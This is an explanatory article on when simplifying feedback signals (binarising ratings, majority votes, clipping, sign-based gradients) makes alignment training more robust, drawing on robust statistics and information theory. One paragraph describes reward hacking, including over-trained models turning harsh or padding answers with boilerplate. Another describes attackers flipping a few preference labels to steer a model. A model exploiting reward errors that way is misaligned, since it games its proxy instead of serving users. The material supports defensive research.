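# When throwing away information makes alignment training more robust

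## How can training on less information ever be better?

After a language model is pretrained on large amounts of text, alignment training steers it towards responses that people want. The supervision for this training comes from ratings, comparisons, test results and classifier scores that mark some responses as better than others. Developers often simplify these signals before training on them. A rating on a five-point scale may become "better" or "worse", and the judgments of several annotators may be combined into a single verdict. Coarsening a signal means replacing it with a function of that signal that takes fewer values.

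Coarsening a training signal, which discards some of its information, can produce a better model when the learner's assumptions about the data are wrong, someone has corrupted the data, or the training process exploits errors in the signal. Real training often has at least one of these problems, though coarsening can still produce a worse model. The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's theorem imply that a learner with the right model of its data and no opponent never gains from coarsening.

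### How supervision reaches a language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing text. Next, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person (or another AI model) picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the early OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

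Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

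The resulting score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people actually want, and a model that chases it without restraint can drift into strange territory. Developers therefore add a KL penalty. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use to train on preferences without a separate reward model:

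optimal probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A small error in the reward can therefore matter a great deal when β is small.

Some tasks need no learned reward model. For code or mathematics, a developer can use a verifier, a program that runs unit tests or compares the final answer with a known one. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, such checkers can give a binary pass or fail. A common algorithm for training on these rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's "advantage"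 is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. GRPO limits how strongly a single update can push, and usually adds a KL penalty. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards give no direction for learning.

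### What coarsening looks like

Suppose an annotator gives one response 5 out of 5 and another 2. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. A pair rated 3 and 2 leaves the same record. Meta used the size of the difference as a margin in the training loss for Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

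A majority vote discards how many annotators agreed. If three of five prefer A, the label is A, just as it would be after a unanimous vote. Clipping discards differences between rewards above a ceiling. If the ceiling is 5, a response that scores 6 and one that scores 60 both get a reward of 5.

The last case is a thresholded classifier. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token (word fragment) of an answer, the probability that the answer will turn out correct. One way Lambert lists to use these estimates is to flag an answer if any of them falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, an answer whose lowest estimate is 0.49 is flagged along with one at 0.02, while an answer at 0.51 passes. This discards nearly all the detail in the estimates, and only differences that cross the cutoff still count, even if they are tiny.

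### Sampled bits and rounded bits

Two ways of reducing a signal to one bit can have very different effects. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. A developer could ask one person at random and record 1 for A or 0 for B. This sampled bit equals 1 with probability 0.7, so its average is 0.7. The developer could instead check whether more than half of people prefer A, and record 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Here, this rounded bit is always 1.

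Out of 100 sampled bits, about 70 will be ones, give or take about five, while all 100 rounded bits will be ones. A has the majority in both sets, but only the sampled bits preserve the 70%. The rounded bits would be the same if 51% of people preferred A, or 99%. However, a single sampled bit is for B 30% of the time. A majority vote falls between sampling and rounding. With three randomly chosen annotators, A wins about 78% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the panel grows.

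A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the sampled bits settles on a score gap of about 0.85, because that gap corresponds to a 70% preference. If it is trained on the rounded bits instead, a wider gap always fits better, so the scores keep moving apart until something else stops them.

Even with the correct gap, the final language model may not choose A 70% of the time. If A and B are the only possible responses and the reference model assigns them equal probability, the KL formula gives A a 70% probability at β = 1, but odds of roughly 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

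### Calibration and proper scoring

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen. Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts are from this. The calculation groups forecasts with similar stated probabilities into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

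Forecasts can have a low expected calibration error without being useful. If the same model reported 72%, its overall success rate, for every question, its expected calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

Proper scoring rules compare forecasts with what happened, so that reporting the true probability gives the best average score. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 averages 0.21 and a forecast of 1 averages 0.30. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the forecast of 0.7 averages 0.42 and the forecast of 1 averages only 0.30, which rewards forecasters for overstating the probability.

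The logarithmic loss behind Bradley–Terry training is a proper scoring rule only relative to the labels in the dataset. If the preference probability is 0.7, the best forecast is 0.7 when the bits are sampled from that probability and 1 when they are rounded.

So a coarse label can get the decision right while getting the probability wrong. Robustness to optimisation is separate from both, because a score can be well calibrated on ordinary responses but badly wrong on the unusual ones that optimisation finds.

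### Why an ideal learner never gains

Let X be the fact of interest, such as which of two responses people really prefer. Let Y be a detailed signal about X, and let Z be a coarser signal computed from Y alone. The data-processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of Y, whether deterministic or random, can add information about X. The two sides are equal when Y has nothing further to offer once Z is known, and in that case the coarsening is harmless.

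The statistician David Blackwell proved a matching result about decisions in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by processing the other, possibly with added noise. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the short argument for the easy half of the theorem, which says that a detailed signal, used well, is never worth less than a garbling of it. Anyone who holds the detailed signal can garble it themselves and then act exactly as they would have acted on the garbled version. The harder half is the converse, that if one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first.

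Blackwell's theorem covers coarsening a signal after it has been produced. It doesn't cover coarsening what the signal describes, which can help. Rauh and colleagues construct a case in which coarsening the input to a noisy channel raises the best achievable payoff from 3/8 to 1/2. By analogy, the theorem covers rounding an annotator's rating, but not condensing two long responses before the annotator compares them.

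### Three ways out

The easy half of Blackwell's theorem assumes that the learner uses the detailed signal in the best possible way. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when a fixed and possibly flawed rule turns data into actions. It proves that, for rules that depend only on the correct belief given the data, more informative data never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief. This is because a finer signal splits one belief into several that average back to it, and concavity means that such a split cannot raise the average loss. The expected loss is always concave for the best possible rule, but it may not be for a flawed one.

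A learner can end up with a flawed rule because of misspecification, a mismatch between the process that produced the data and the process the learner assumes. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a small example in which a bet pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so betting makes sense when the claim is more than 60% likely. The claim starts out 50% likely. A signal then gives one of three equally likely readings, after which the correct probability is 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%. Someone who reasons correctly bets after either of the two higher readings and earns 5 on average.

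Now suppose an agent moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. After the middle reading, it believes 56.25%, declines a good bet, and earns about 4.6 overall. If the middle and upper readings are merged into one, the correct probability becomes 75%. The agent then believes 62.5%, bets, and earns the full 5, so removing the distinction between the two readings completely corrects its mistake of declining the bet.

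The result is more general than the example. Whitmeyer considers agents who distort correct beliefs in a fixed way and shows that, apart from a narrow exception with only two possible states, every departure from Bayes' law makes some coarser signal better than some finer one in some decision problem. The proof establishes only that such cases exist, so a developer still has to find the right coarsening. Merging the same two readings would cost a correct reasoner money if the bet were worth taking only above 80%.

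Sometimes the learner has no usable model of part of the data. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must tell flu from tuberculosis and learns the patient's address, without knowing how address relates to disease. If one patient in three has tuberculosis, always guessing flu gives an error rate of one third, whatever the relation is. A doctor who uses the address and guards against the worst possible relation ends up tossing a coin, with an error rate of one half. This argument is about worst cases, but Grünwald and Halpern also note that a Bayesian who trusts a single prior should always use all the evidence.

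Discarding information can also help when some of the data are corrupted. Suppose ten annotators rate how many points better one answer is than the other. Six favour A by 5 points and four favour B by 5, so A wins both the average and the vote. If one of B's supporters now claims a margin of 95, the average swings to B, but A still wins the vote 6 to 4. In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures this kind of protection. It is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. However, the vote would also ignore the 95 if it were sincere, for instance because B would spare that person a serious harm.

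Annotators with a stake in the outcome may also change their reports in response to how the learner uses them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes the trade-off: the more a decision responds to someone's data, the more that person manipulates the data, making it less informative. Blackwell's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a learner can freely discard detail in private while everything else stays the same. In a game, the other players react to changes in what someone knows, and *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points to cases in which a player would prefer a noisier signal for that reason.

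The remaining way that more information can hurt doesn't require anyone to lie, because training itself pushes a model toward responses that the signal overrates. If a reward model overrates some odd response by 5 points, then at β = 0.5 the KL formula gives that response about 22,000 times the weight it deserves relative to a correctly scored one. The error may have been too rare to matter in the original data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports a mild version of this in Anthropic models trained on AI-generated preference labels. Over-trained models became too harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

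A less detailed reward can leave fewer errors to exploit. Liu and colleagues compare process reward models, which score every step of a model's reasoning, with outcome rewards, which score only the complete answer. Step scores are often better for choosing among several candidate solutions. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can outperform them and step scores may lead to severe reward hacking, possibly because the step labels are noisy. This comparison only suggests that less detail can help, because an outcome reward comes from a separate judgement and is not strictly a coarser version of the step scores. But it shows that how well a signal picks out good answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a training target.

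## What does robust statistics say that discarding buys and costs?

Robust statistics studies how reliable an estimate remains when some of the data are wrong or the assumed model is slightly inaccurate. Statisticians developed most of it from the 1960s onwards for scientific and industrial measurements, but the mathematics applies equally well to annotators' ratings. Limiting the influence of extreme values protects an estimate against errors but usually makes it less precise, and the theory quantifies both effects.

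### A model of bad data

The statistician Peter Huber set out the standard model in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Suppose honest ratings follow some distribution F, such as a normal (Gaussian) bell curve. In Huber's contamination model, each rating comes from F with probability 1 − c, and from some other distribution H with probability c:

distribution of the data = (1 − c) × F + c × H

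H can be anything, so the bad ratings may be typing errors, answers to the wrong question or numbers that an opponent chose. The learner wants to know about F but cannot tell which ratings came from H. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes a stronger opponent, who looks at the whole sample and then replaces any share c of it. This opponent can remove inconvenient ratings as well as add false ones.

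Data is often contaminated even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) gathered figures from engineering, industry, medicine and seismology, and concluded that it is normal for 5–10% of the values in a dataset to be wrong.

The influence of an observation is how far it moves the estimate. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) describes one way to measure it, which is to add a rating x to a sample, record how much the estimate changes, and multiply the change by the new sample size. For the mean, the influence is x minus the average of the other ratings, which grows without limit as x grows. For the median, it levels off, because ratings of 9 and 700 both lie above the middle and so have the same effect. The breakdown point, introduced earlier, covers many bad observations acting together.

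### Ten ratings and a typing error

Suppose ten annotators rate a response 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The mean is 6.7, and the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth ratings, is 7. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest ratings and averages the other eight. A clipped mean, which statisticians call a winsorised mean, keeps all ten but raises the lowest to match the second lowest and lowers the highest to match the second highest. Now suppose an error turns one or two of the 7s into 700.

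| Estimate | Original ratings | One 7 becomes 700 | Two 7s become 700 | Bad ratings needed for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7 | 76.0 | 145.3 | 1 of 10 |
| Median | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5 of 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.75 | 7.0 | 93.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Clipped mean | 6.7 | 7.0 | 145.4 | 2 of 10 |

Trimming or clipping one rating at each end protects against one absurd value but fails completely with two, though heavier trimming would tolerate more. In large samples, the mean's breakdown point falls to zero while the median's stays at about 50%, which Rousseeuw notes is the limit for any estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data. Once most of the ratings are bad, there is no way to distinguish them from the good ones by their values alone.

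A developer could instead clip every rating to the limits of the scale. The 700 then becomes a 10, and the mean is 7.0. Bad ratings can't push this mean above 10, however many there are, so the breakdown point is not very informative here. But each bad rating can still move the mean by up to a point, and ten can move it anywhere on the scale.

A common rule for deleting outliers removes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it can never remove anything from a set of ten ratings. An extreme value inflates the standard deviation as well as the mean, so it can never be more than 2.85 standard deviations away. In Rousseeuw's example, which uses the logarithms of ten people's incomes, one income is far above the rest but lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. It lies 31 units from the median when the unit is based on the spread of the middle half of the data.

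### The price when the data are clean

If the ratings are Gaussian and uncorrupted, the median is about 64% (2/π) as efficient as the mean, so the median of 157 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 100.

Much of this loss is avoidable. The mean is the point at which the deviations above and below it cancel out. The median balances only the signs of the deviations, so each rating counts as +1 or −1. Huber's estimator is a compromise that counts small deviations in full and clips large ones. According to Rousseeuw, clipping at 1.345 standard deviations keeps 95% efficiency on Gaussian data and the 50% breakdown point. Clipping only the large deviations therefore loses 5% of the efficiency, compared with 36% when every deviation is reduced to one bit.

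The mean also loses efficiency quickly when the data are slightly worse than the model assumes. Hampel reports a calculation by John Tukey in which up to 10% of observations come from a bell curve three times as wide as the rest, a mild error that would be hard to spot by eye. At 10%, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, and the mean is no longer better than the median. The mean calculated after trimming 6% of the observations from each end stays at about 95% efficiency or better over the whole range.

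Corruption can still shift an estimator that has a high breakdown point. Kamath gives the median's error on n Gaussian observations as roughly 1/√n + c, up to constant factors, where c is the fraction of corrupted data. More data shrinks only the first term. Rousseeuw's formula for the median's worst-case shift gives 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of the data are bad and 0.97 when 40% are. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

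### When the tail is the signal

Everything so far assumes that extreme values are mistakes. If they are real, clipping them adds a bias that more data cannot remove. Hampel gives average income as an example of a quantity for which robust methods are unsuitable. Converted back into dollars, nine of the ten incomes in Rousseeuw's example lie between about $14,000 and $35,000, and the tenth is about $4 million. The median is about $21,500 and the mean about $423,000. The median describes a typical person well, but someone forecasting tax revenue needs the mean.

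The same thing can happen with feedback on a model. Suppose a piece of medical advice helps 95 of 100 users a little and seriously harms the other five. The 95 rate its effect as +1 and the five rate it as −50. The average is −1.55, so the advice does harm overall. If a developer clips ratings at −5, the average becomes +0.70. The median is +1. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, warns that some outliers are genuine and may be the most important observations in the sample.

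Data alone cannot always show whether a tail is real. In a proof from *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), a bell curve has its far right tail cut off, which lowers its mean, and an opponent then adds false observations exactly where the tail was. The result looks just like an uncorrupted bell curve, so no method can tell the two cases apart, even though their true means differ. Deciding to clip therefore requires outside knowledge of where extreme values come from.

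### Yes-or-no labels

If labels can only be 0 or 1, none can be extreme, so corrupting one label among 100 moves the average by at most 0.01. Corruption can only flip labels, and the damage depends on how many are flipped and which ones.

Suppose that the true probability of a preference for A is η, and that each label flips with probability ε, whatever it says. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that did not flip or a vote for B that did:

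recorded probability = η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε = (1 − 2ε)η + ε

With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.74. Flipping multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it from 0.4 to 0.24. This factor is positive whenever ε is below one half, so the labels still favour A. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows this for decisions in general. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, equal flip rates only rescale and shift the average loss, so the best decision rule stays the same. But the recorded probability is wrong, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn a score gap of 1.05 from these labels instead of the true gap of 2.20.

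A learner who knows the flip rate ε can recover the true preference rate by subtracting ε from the recorded rate and dividing by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, a recorded rate of 0.74 becomes (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corresponding correction for direct preference optimisation and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The correction also magnifies random error. Offsetting this takes about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and about 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the labels are pure noise. If everyone truly prefers B in some comparison, every recorded vote for A is a flip, so the share of votes for A estimates ε. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) uses low recorded probabilities of this kind to estimate the flip rate.

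Unequal flip rates can change the winner. Suppose A is a plain but correct answer that 60% of careful readers would prefer, and B is a fluent answer with a subtle mistake. If 40% of the votes that should go to A are recorded for B, and none flip the other way, A's recorded share is only 36%. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy data, points out that this noise preserves the ranking of cases but moves the right cutoff. Here the cutoff would need to drop from 50% to 30%, and a developer who looks only at the noisy labels would not know that.

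Also, the guarantee for equal flip rates concerns the best possible decision rule, which a simple model may be unable to represent. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites an earlier finding that even mild, symmetric label flipping can make linear models perform little better than random guessing.

An attacker would choose which labels to flip rather than flip them at random. Suppose 10 comparisons out of 1,000 concern a rare kind of request, and every label is initially correct. Flipping six of those ten corrupts only 0.6% of the dataset but reverses the majority on that kind of request. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who choose their flips to steer a model towards a particular behaviour. One of its proposed defences removes the comparisons with the highest impact on training and trains on the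 rest. This is a form of trimming based on impact instead of numerical size. Like other trimming, it can discard good data, since a rare but genuine comparison can also have a high impact.

### Five annotators and a vote

When labels are yes or no, a majority vote is their median. Suppose five annotators judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

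10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If five annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If two of the five collude to always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest annotators are, which happens 34.3% of the time (0.7³). Even one annotator who always votes wrong lowers the majority's accuracy to 65.2%, below the 70% of a single honest annotator.

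A bigger panel helps if the number of colluders stays the same. With two colluders among fifteen annotators, the vote is right 83.5% of the time, about as good as five honest people. If the colluders make up 40% of the larger panel too, it is right only 19.6% of the time. The honest annotators supply correct votes from 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the panel on average, and a larger panel only makes that losing share more certain to lose. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, the colluding share has to stay below 2/7, or about 29%. The median's 50% breakdown point applies in full only when the honest votes are always right. (Whether the winning verdict makes a better training label than the five separate votes is another matter, as is what annotators do when they can gain by lying.)

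### Errors that everyone shares

The 83.7% also depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently. If all five were instead wrong together 30% of the time and right together otherwise, the vote would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator, and adding more annotators who made the same mistakes would not help.

AI judges, which developers often use in place of human annotators, come close to this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that correlation, ten judges are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). Adding more judges of this kind could never raise that number above 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of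 nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes and found that it did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Picking stronger models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

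No rule for combining votes can remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose all annotators overrate long answers by two points. The mean, median, trimmed mean and clipped mean of the ratings all rise by two points. The ratings would be the same if long answers really were two points better, so a rule that uses only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires information from a source other than the annotators. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method, and note that errors common to most judges call for a different method from errors concentrated in a smaller group.

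### Giving up certainty on purpose

A related problem arises when the learner's model is slightly wrong about all the data. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it to a posterior probability according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. With enough data, the learner becomes extremely confident even about differences that exist only because the model is imperfect. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) addresses this by limiting how much evidence a dataset can provide.

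In one example, a laboratory wants to know whether an outcome has a probability of exactly 50%. The prior gives this hypothesis a one-half chance and spreads the rest evenly over all other probabilities. The true value is 50%, but small recording errors make the outcome appear 51% of the time. After 100,000 trials at that frequency, the usual Bayesian calculation gives the true hypothesis a probability of about one in two million.

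Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior uses a weaker fact than the exact data. It assumes only that the uncorrupted data would have looked similar to what the laboratory recorded. If KL divergence measures the similarity, and the size of the corruption has an exponential prior, the result is approximately the usual calculation with the likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) raised to the power 1 / (1 + n/α). This makes n observations count as

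n / (1 + n/α)

The number α sets the tolerance. To allow for errors that shift the frequency by about 0.02, Miller and Dunson set α = 1 / (2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The 100,000 trials then count as about 1,235, and no number of trials can count as more than 1,250. The hypothesis of 50% still has a probability of about 96%. If the outcome appeared 56% of the time instead, that probability would drop to about 0.4%, so the method still detects a discrepancy well beyond the tolerance.

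The drawback is that if the 51% preference were real, no amount of data would reveal it. Miller and Dunson call this the main disadvantage, because the conclusions are vaguer than they need to be when the model is better than expected. The method also doesn't find or remove the errors. The best estimate stays close to 51%, and only the confidence in it changes. Whether the method is worth using depends on the size of the dataset. A few hundred comparisons could not establish a 51% preference anyway, but a million could produce a reward model with complete confidence in a preference that came only from the layout of the rating screen.

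Coarsening is also related to trimming. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows that, with a different measure of similarity and a large dataset, maximising the coarsened likelihood is approximately the same as giving observations different weights.

### Voting on gradients

Majority voting can also protect training. A neural network learns by following a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give the direction and strength of the change needed. In large training runs, many machines ("workers") each compute a gradient on their own share of the data, and a server averages the gradients. One worker that sends an enormous number can ruin the average, as with the mean of ten ratings.

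In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) reduce every number to its sign. For each parameter, a worker sends only "up" or "down", the server takes a majority vote, and the parameter moves by a fixed amount in the winning direction. Sending each number takes one bit instead of 32, and every worker has the same influence.

They prove that training still converges when fewer than half the workers are faulty. If q is the share of faulty workers, the noise term in their bound grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2q), the same expression as in the flip-rate correction. With three faulty workers out of seven, the factor is 7. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier still learned when three of seven workers sent the opposite of their true signs, though training was slightly unstable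 until the researchers reduced the step size. When they compared voting with Multi-Krum, a method that excludes outlying gradients, Multi-Krum collapsed once there were more faulty workers than it allowed for, while voting got worse gradually. With no faulty workers, voting finished training about 25% sooner than ordinary averaging, but with slightly lower accuracy on new images.

The proof covers only opponents who must decide how to rescale, randomise or reverse a faulty worker's gradient before seeing it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful opponents may steer training towards a bad solution, and they guarantee only that training converges, not that the result is good.

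Voting on each parameter separately has a further weakness in large models. Kamath explains that when a median is taken one coordinate at a time, the error from a fixed share of corrupted data can grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, because small shifts in each coordinate add up. In 2016, researchers found efficient ways to avoid this by looking for directions in which the data vary suspiciously much. This check needs the sizes of the numbers, which signSGD discards, so here keeping them helps to catch the corruption.

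The method can also fail when no worker is faulty. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the noise in each gradient is symmetric with a single peak, and they give an example where it isn't. Suppose a component of the gradient equals 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, but its sign is negative 90% of the time, so most updates based on the sign move the parameter the wrong way. Voting makes this worse, because the majority of seven workers is wrong 99.7% of the time. As with the medical advice, the rare large values determine the sign of the average, but a vote on signs follows the median.

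If each worker averages 100 examples before taking the sign, the sign is right more than 99.9% of the time. Coarsening only after averaging keeps the information in the tail, but it cannot limit the influence of a single bad example within a worker's batch.

*Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that majority voting also converges when extreme values are common, as long as the noise is symmetric, and tests sign-based training on a language model with 130 million parameters. For cases in which signSGD does not converge, *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes StoSignSGD, a new method that provably fixes the problem by adding structured noise to the sign. Random signs can succeed where fixed ones fail because their average stays proportional to the average gradient, just as sampling bits preserves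 a probability that rounding would lose. If a gradient of 50 always produces a plus, and a gradient of −1 produces a plus 49% of the time and a minus 51%, the average sign in the example is +0.082, which is the average gradient of 4.1 divided by 50.

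## Is a majority vote a better training label than the separate votes?

The majority vote of five independent annotators can be a better label than any single vote (83.7% accurate instead of 70% in the earlier example), but it replaces five labels with one. A learner trained on all five votes can average them itself, so it isn't obvious that taking the majority first should help.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) answers the question mathematically. If the learner has an accurate model of how labellers make mistakes, the separate votes lead to better decisions and probabilities. If that model is wrong, majority votes can lead to better decisions, but the probabilities are still overconfident.

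### Two ways to use the same votes

Suppose there are n examples, and each of m labellers answers yes or no to every one. A list of numbers, the features, describes each example. A list of weights turns the features into a score: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. A positive score means that yes is the right answer, and a score far from zero means that the case is clear. The labellers follow this score imperfectly:

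P(labeller j says yes) = σⱼ(score)

Here σⱼ is labeller j's link function. It equals one half when the score is zero, and is higher for positive scores and lower for negative ones. All labellers therefore draw the boundary between yes and no in the same place, and differ only in how reliably their answers follow it. A simple Bradley–Terry reward model has the same form, with the logistic function as its link and the differences between the features of responses A and B as its features.

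Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the weights. Both use logistic regression, which assumes a logistic link, but one trains on all n × m separate votes and the other on the n majority verdicts.

An estimate of the weights can be wrong in direction or in scale. The direction determines the boundary, and therefore every yes-or-no decision. The scale controls how quickly the predicted probability moves away from 50% as examples get further from the boundary. Doubling all the weights changes no decision, but it turns a prediction of 70% into one of 84%. Good classification therefore needs only the right direction, while calibration needs both the right direction and the right scale.

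### When the learner's model is right

If every labeller's link really is logistic and the features are Gaussian, training on the separate votes recovers both the direction and the scale. The variance of the estimated direction then falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labellers, compared with 1/√m for majority votes. Sixteen times as many labellers would therefore cut the variance by a factor of 16 with separate votes, but only by a factor of 4 with majority votes. The scale learned from majority votes also grows roughly in proportion to √m, so adding labellers makes the model more overconfident.

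A panel of 25 shows where the overconfidence comes from. The table gives the score gap that a Bradley–Terry model would need to match each probability.

| Chance that one labeller says yes | Score gap | Chance that a majority of 25 says yes | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 85% | 1.70 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 98% | 4.03 |

Majority voting makes each gap four to five times as large, close to the square root of 25. A model that learns these larger gaps predicts the panel's majority vote accurately but is far too confident about how one person would vote.

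Progress on direction is slower for a related reason. A label helps locate the boundary only if it could plausibly have gone either way. With 25 voters, an example at 70% gets the same label nearly every time, as does one at 95%. With m voters, only examples within about 1/√m of a 50% chance stay uncertain, and with Gaussian features these make up about 1/√m of the data. At the boundary itself, the majority label from a large panel keeps about 64% of the information in the separate votes, which is also the efficiency of the median on Gaussian data. The information from each uncertain example therefore grows like m, but the share of such examples shrinks like 1/√m, so the total useful information grows like √m instead of m.

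Cheng and colleagues prove that no method that sees only the verdicts can beat the 1/√m rate, and that verdicts alone cannot reveal the scale unless the learner knows the link function and the number of voters. Someone who knows that five people voted independently can convert the majority's 83.7% back into each voter's 70%. Even then, estimating the scale gets harder as the panel grows, because almost every verdict becomes predictable.

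### Hard problems lose less than easy ones

The cost of voting depends on how many examples lie near the boundary. Suppose the share of examples whose chance of a yes lies within ε of one half is proportional to ε^β, for small ε. With Gaussian features β is 1, so halving the window halves the share. A β near zero means that a large share of the examples are close to coin tosses, and a large β means that hardly any are. The variance of the direction learned from verdicts is then proportional to

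1 / (√m)^(2 − β)

while the variance from separate votes is proportional to 1/m whatever β is. The table gives the effect of using 16 times as many labellers.

| β | Variance with separate votes | Variance with majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (many close calls) | falls to 1/16 | falls to 1/8 |
| 1 (Gaussian features) | falls to 1/16 | falls to 1/4 |
| 2 (few close calls) | falls to 1/16 | stays the same |
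| 3 (very few close calls) | falls to 1/16 | becomes 4 times as large |

So majority voting loses little compared with keeping the separate votes when problems are very noisy, but adding voters can make the result worse on easy problems. When there are hardly any close calls, many boundaries can separate the yes verdicts from the no verdicts perfectly, and the data provide no good basis for choosing among them. Logistic regression also becomes unstable because, as with rounded bits, increasing the scale always improves the fit to perfectly separated labels.

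### When the learner's model is wrong

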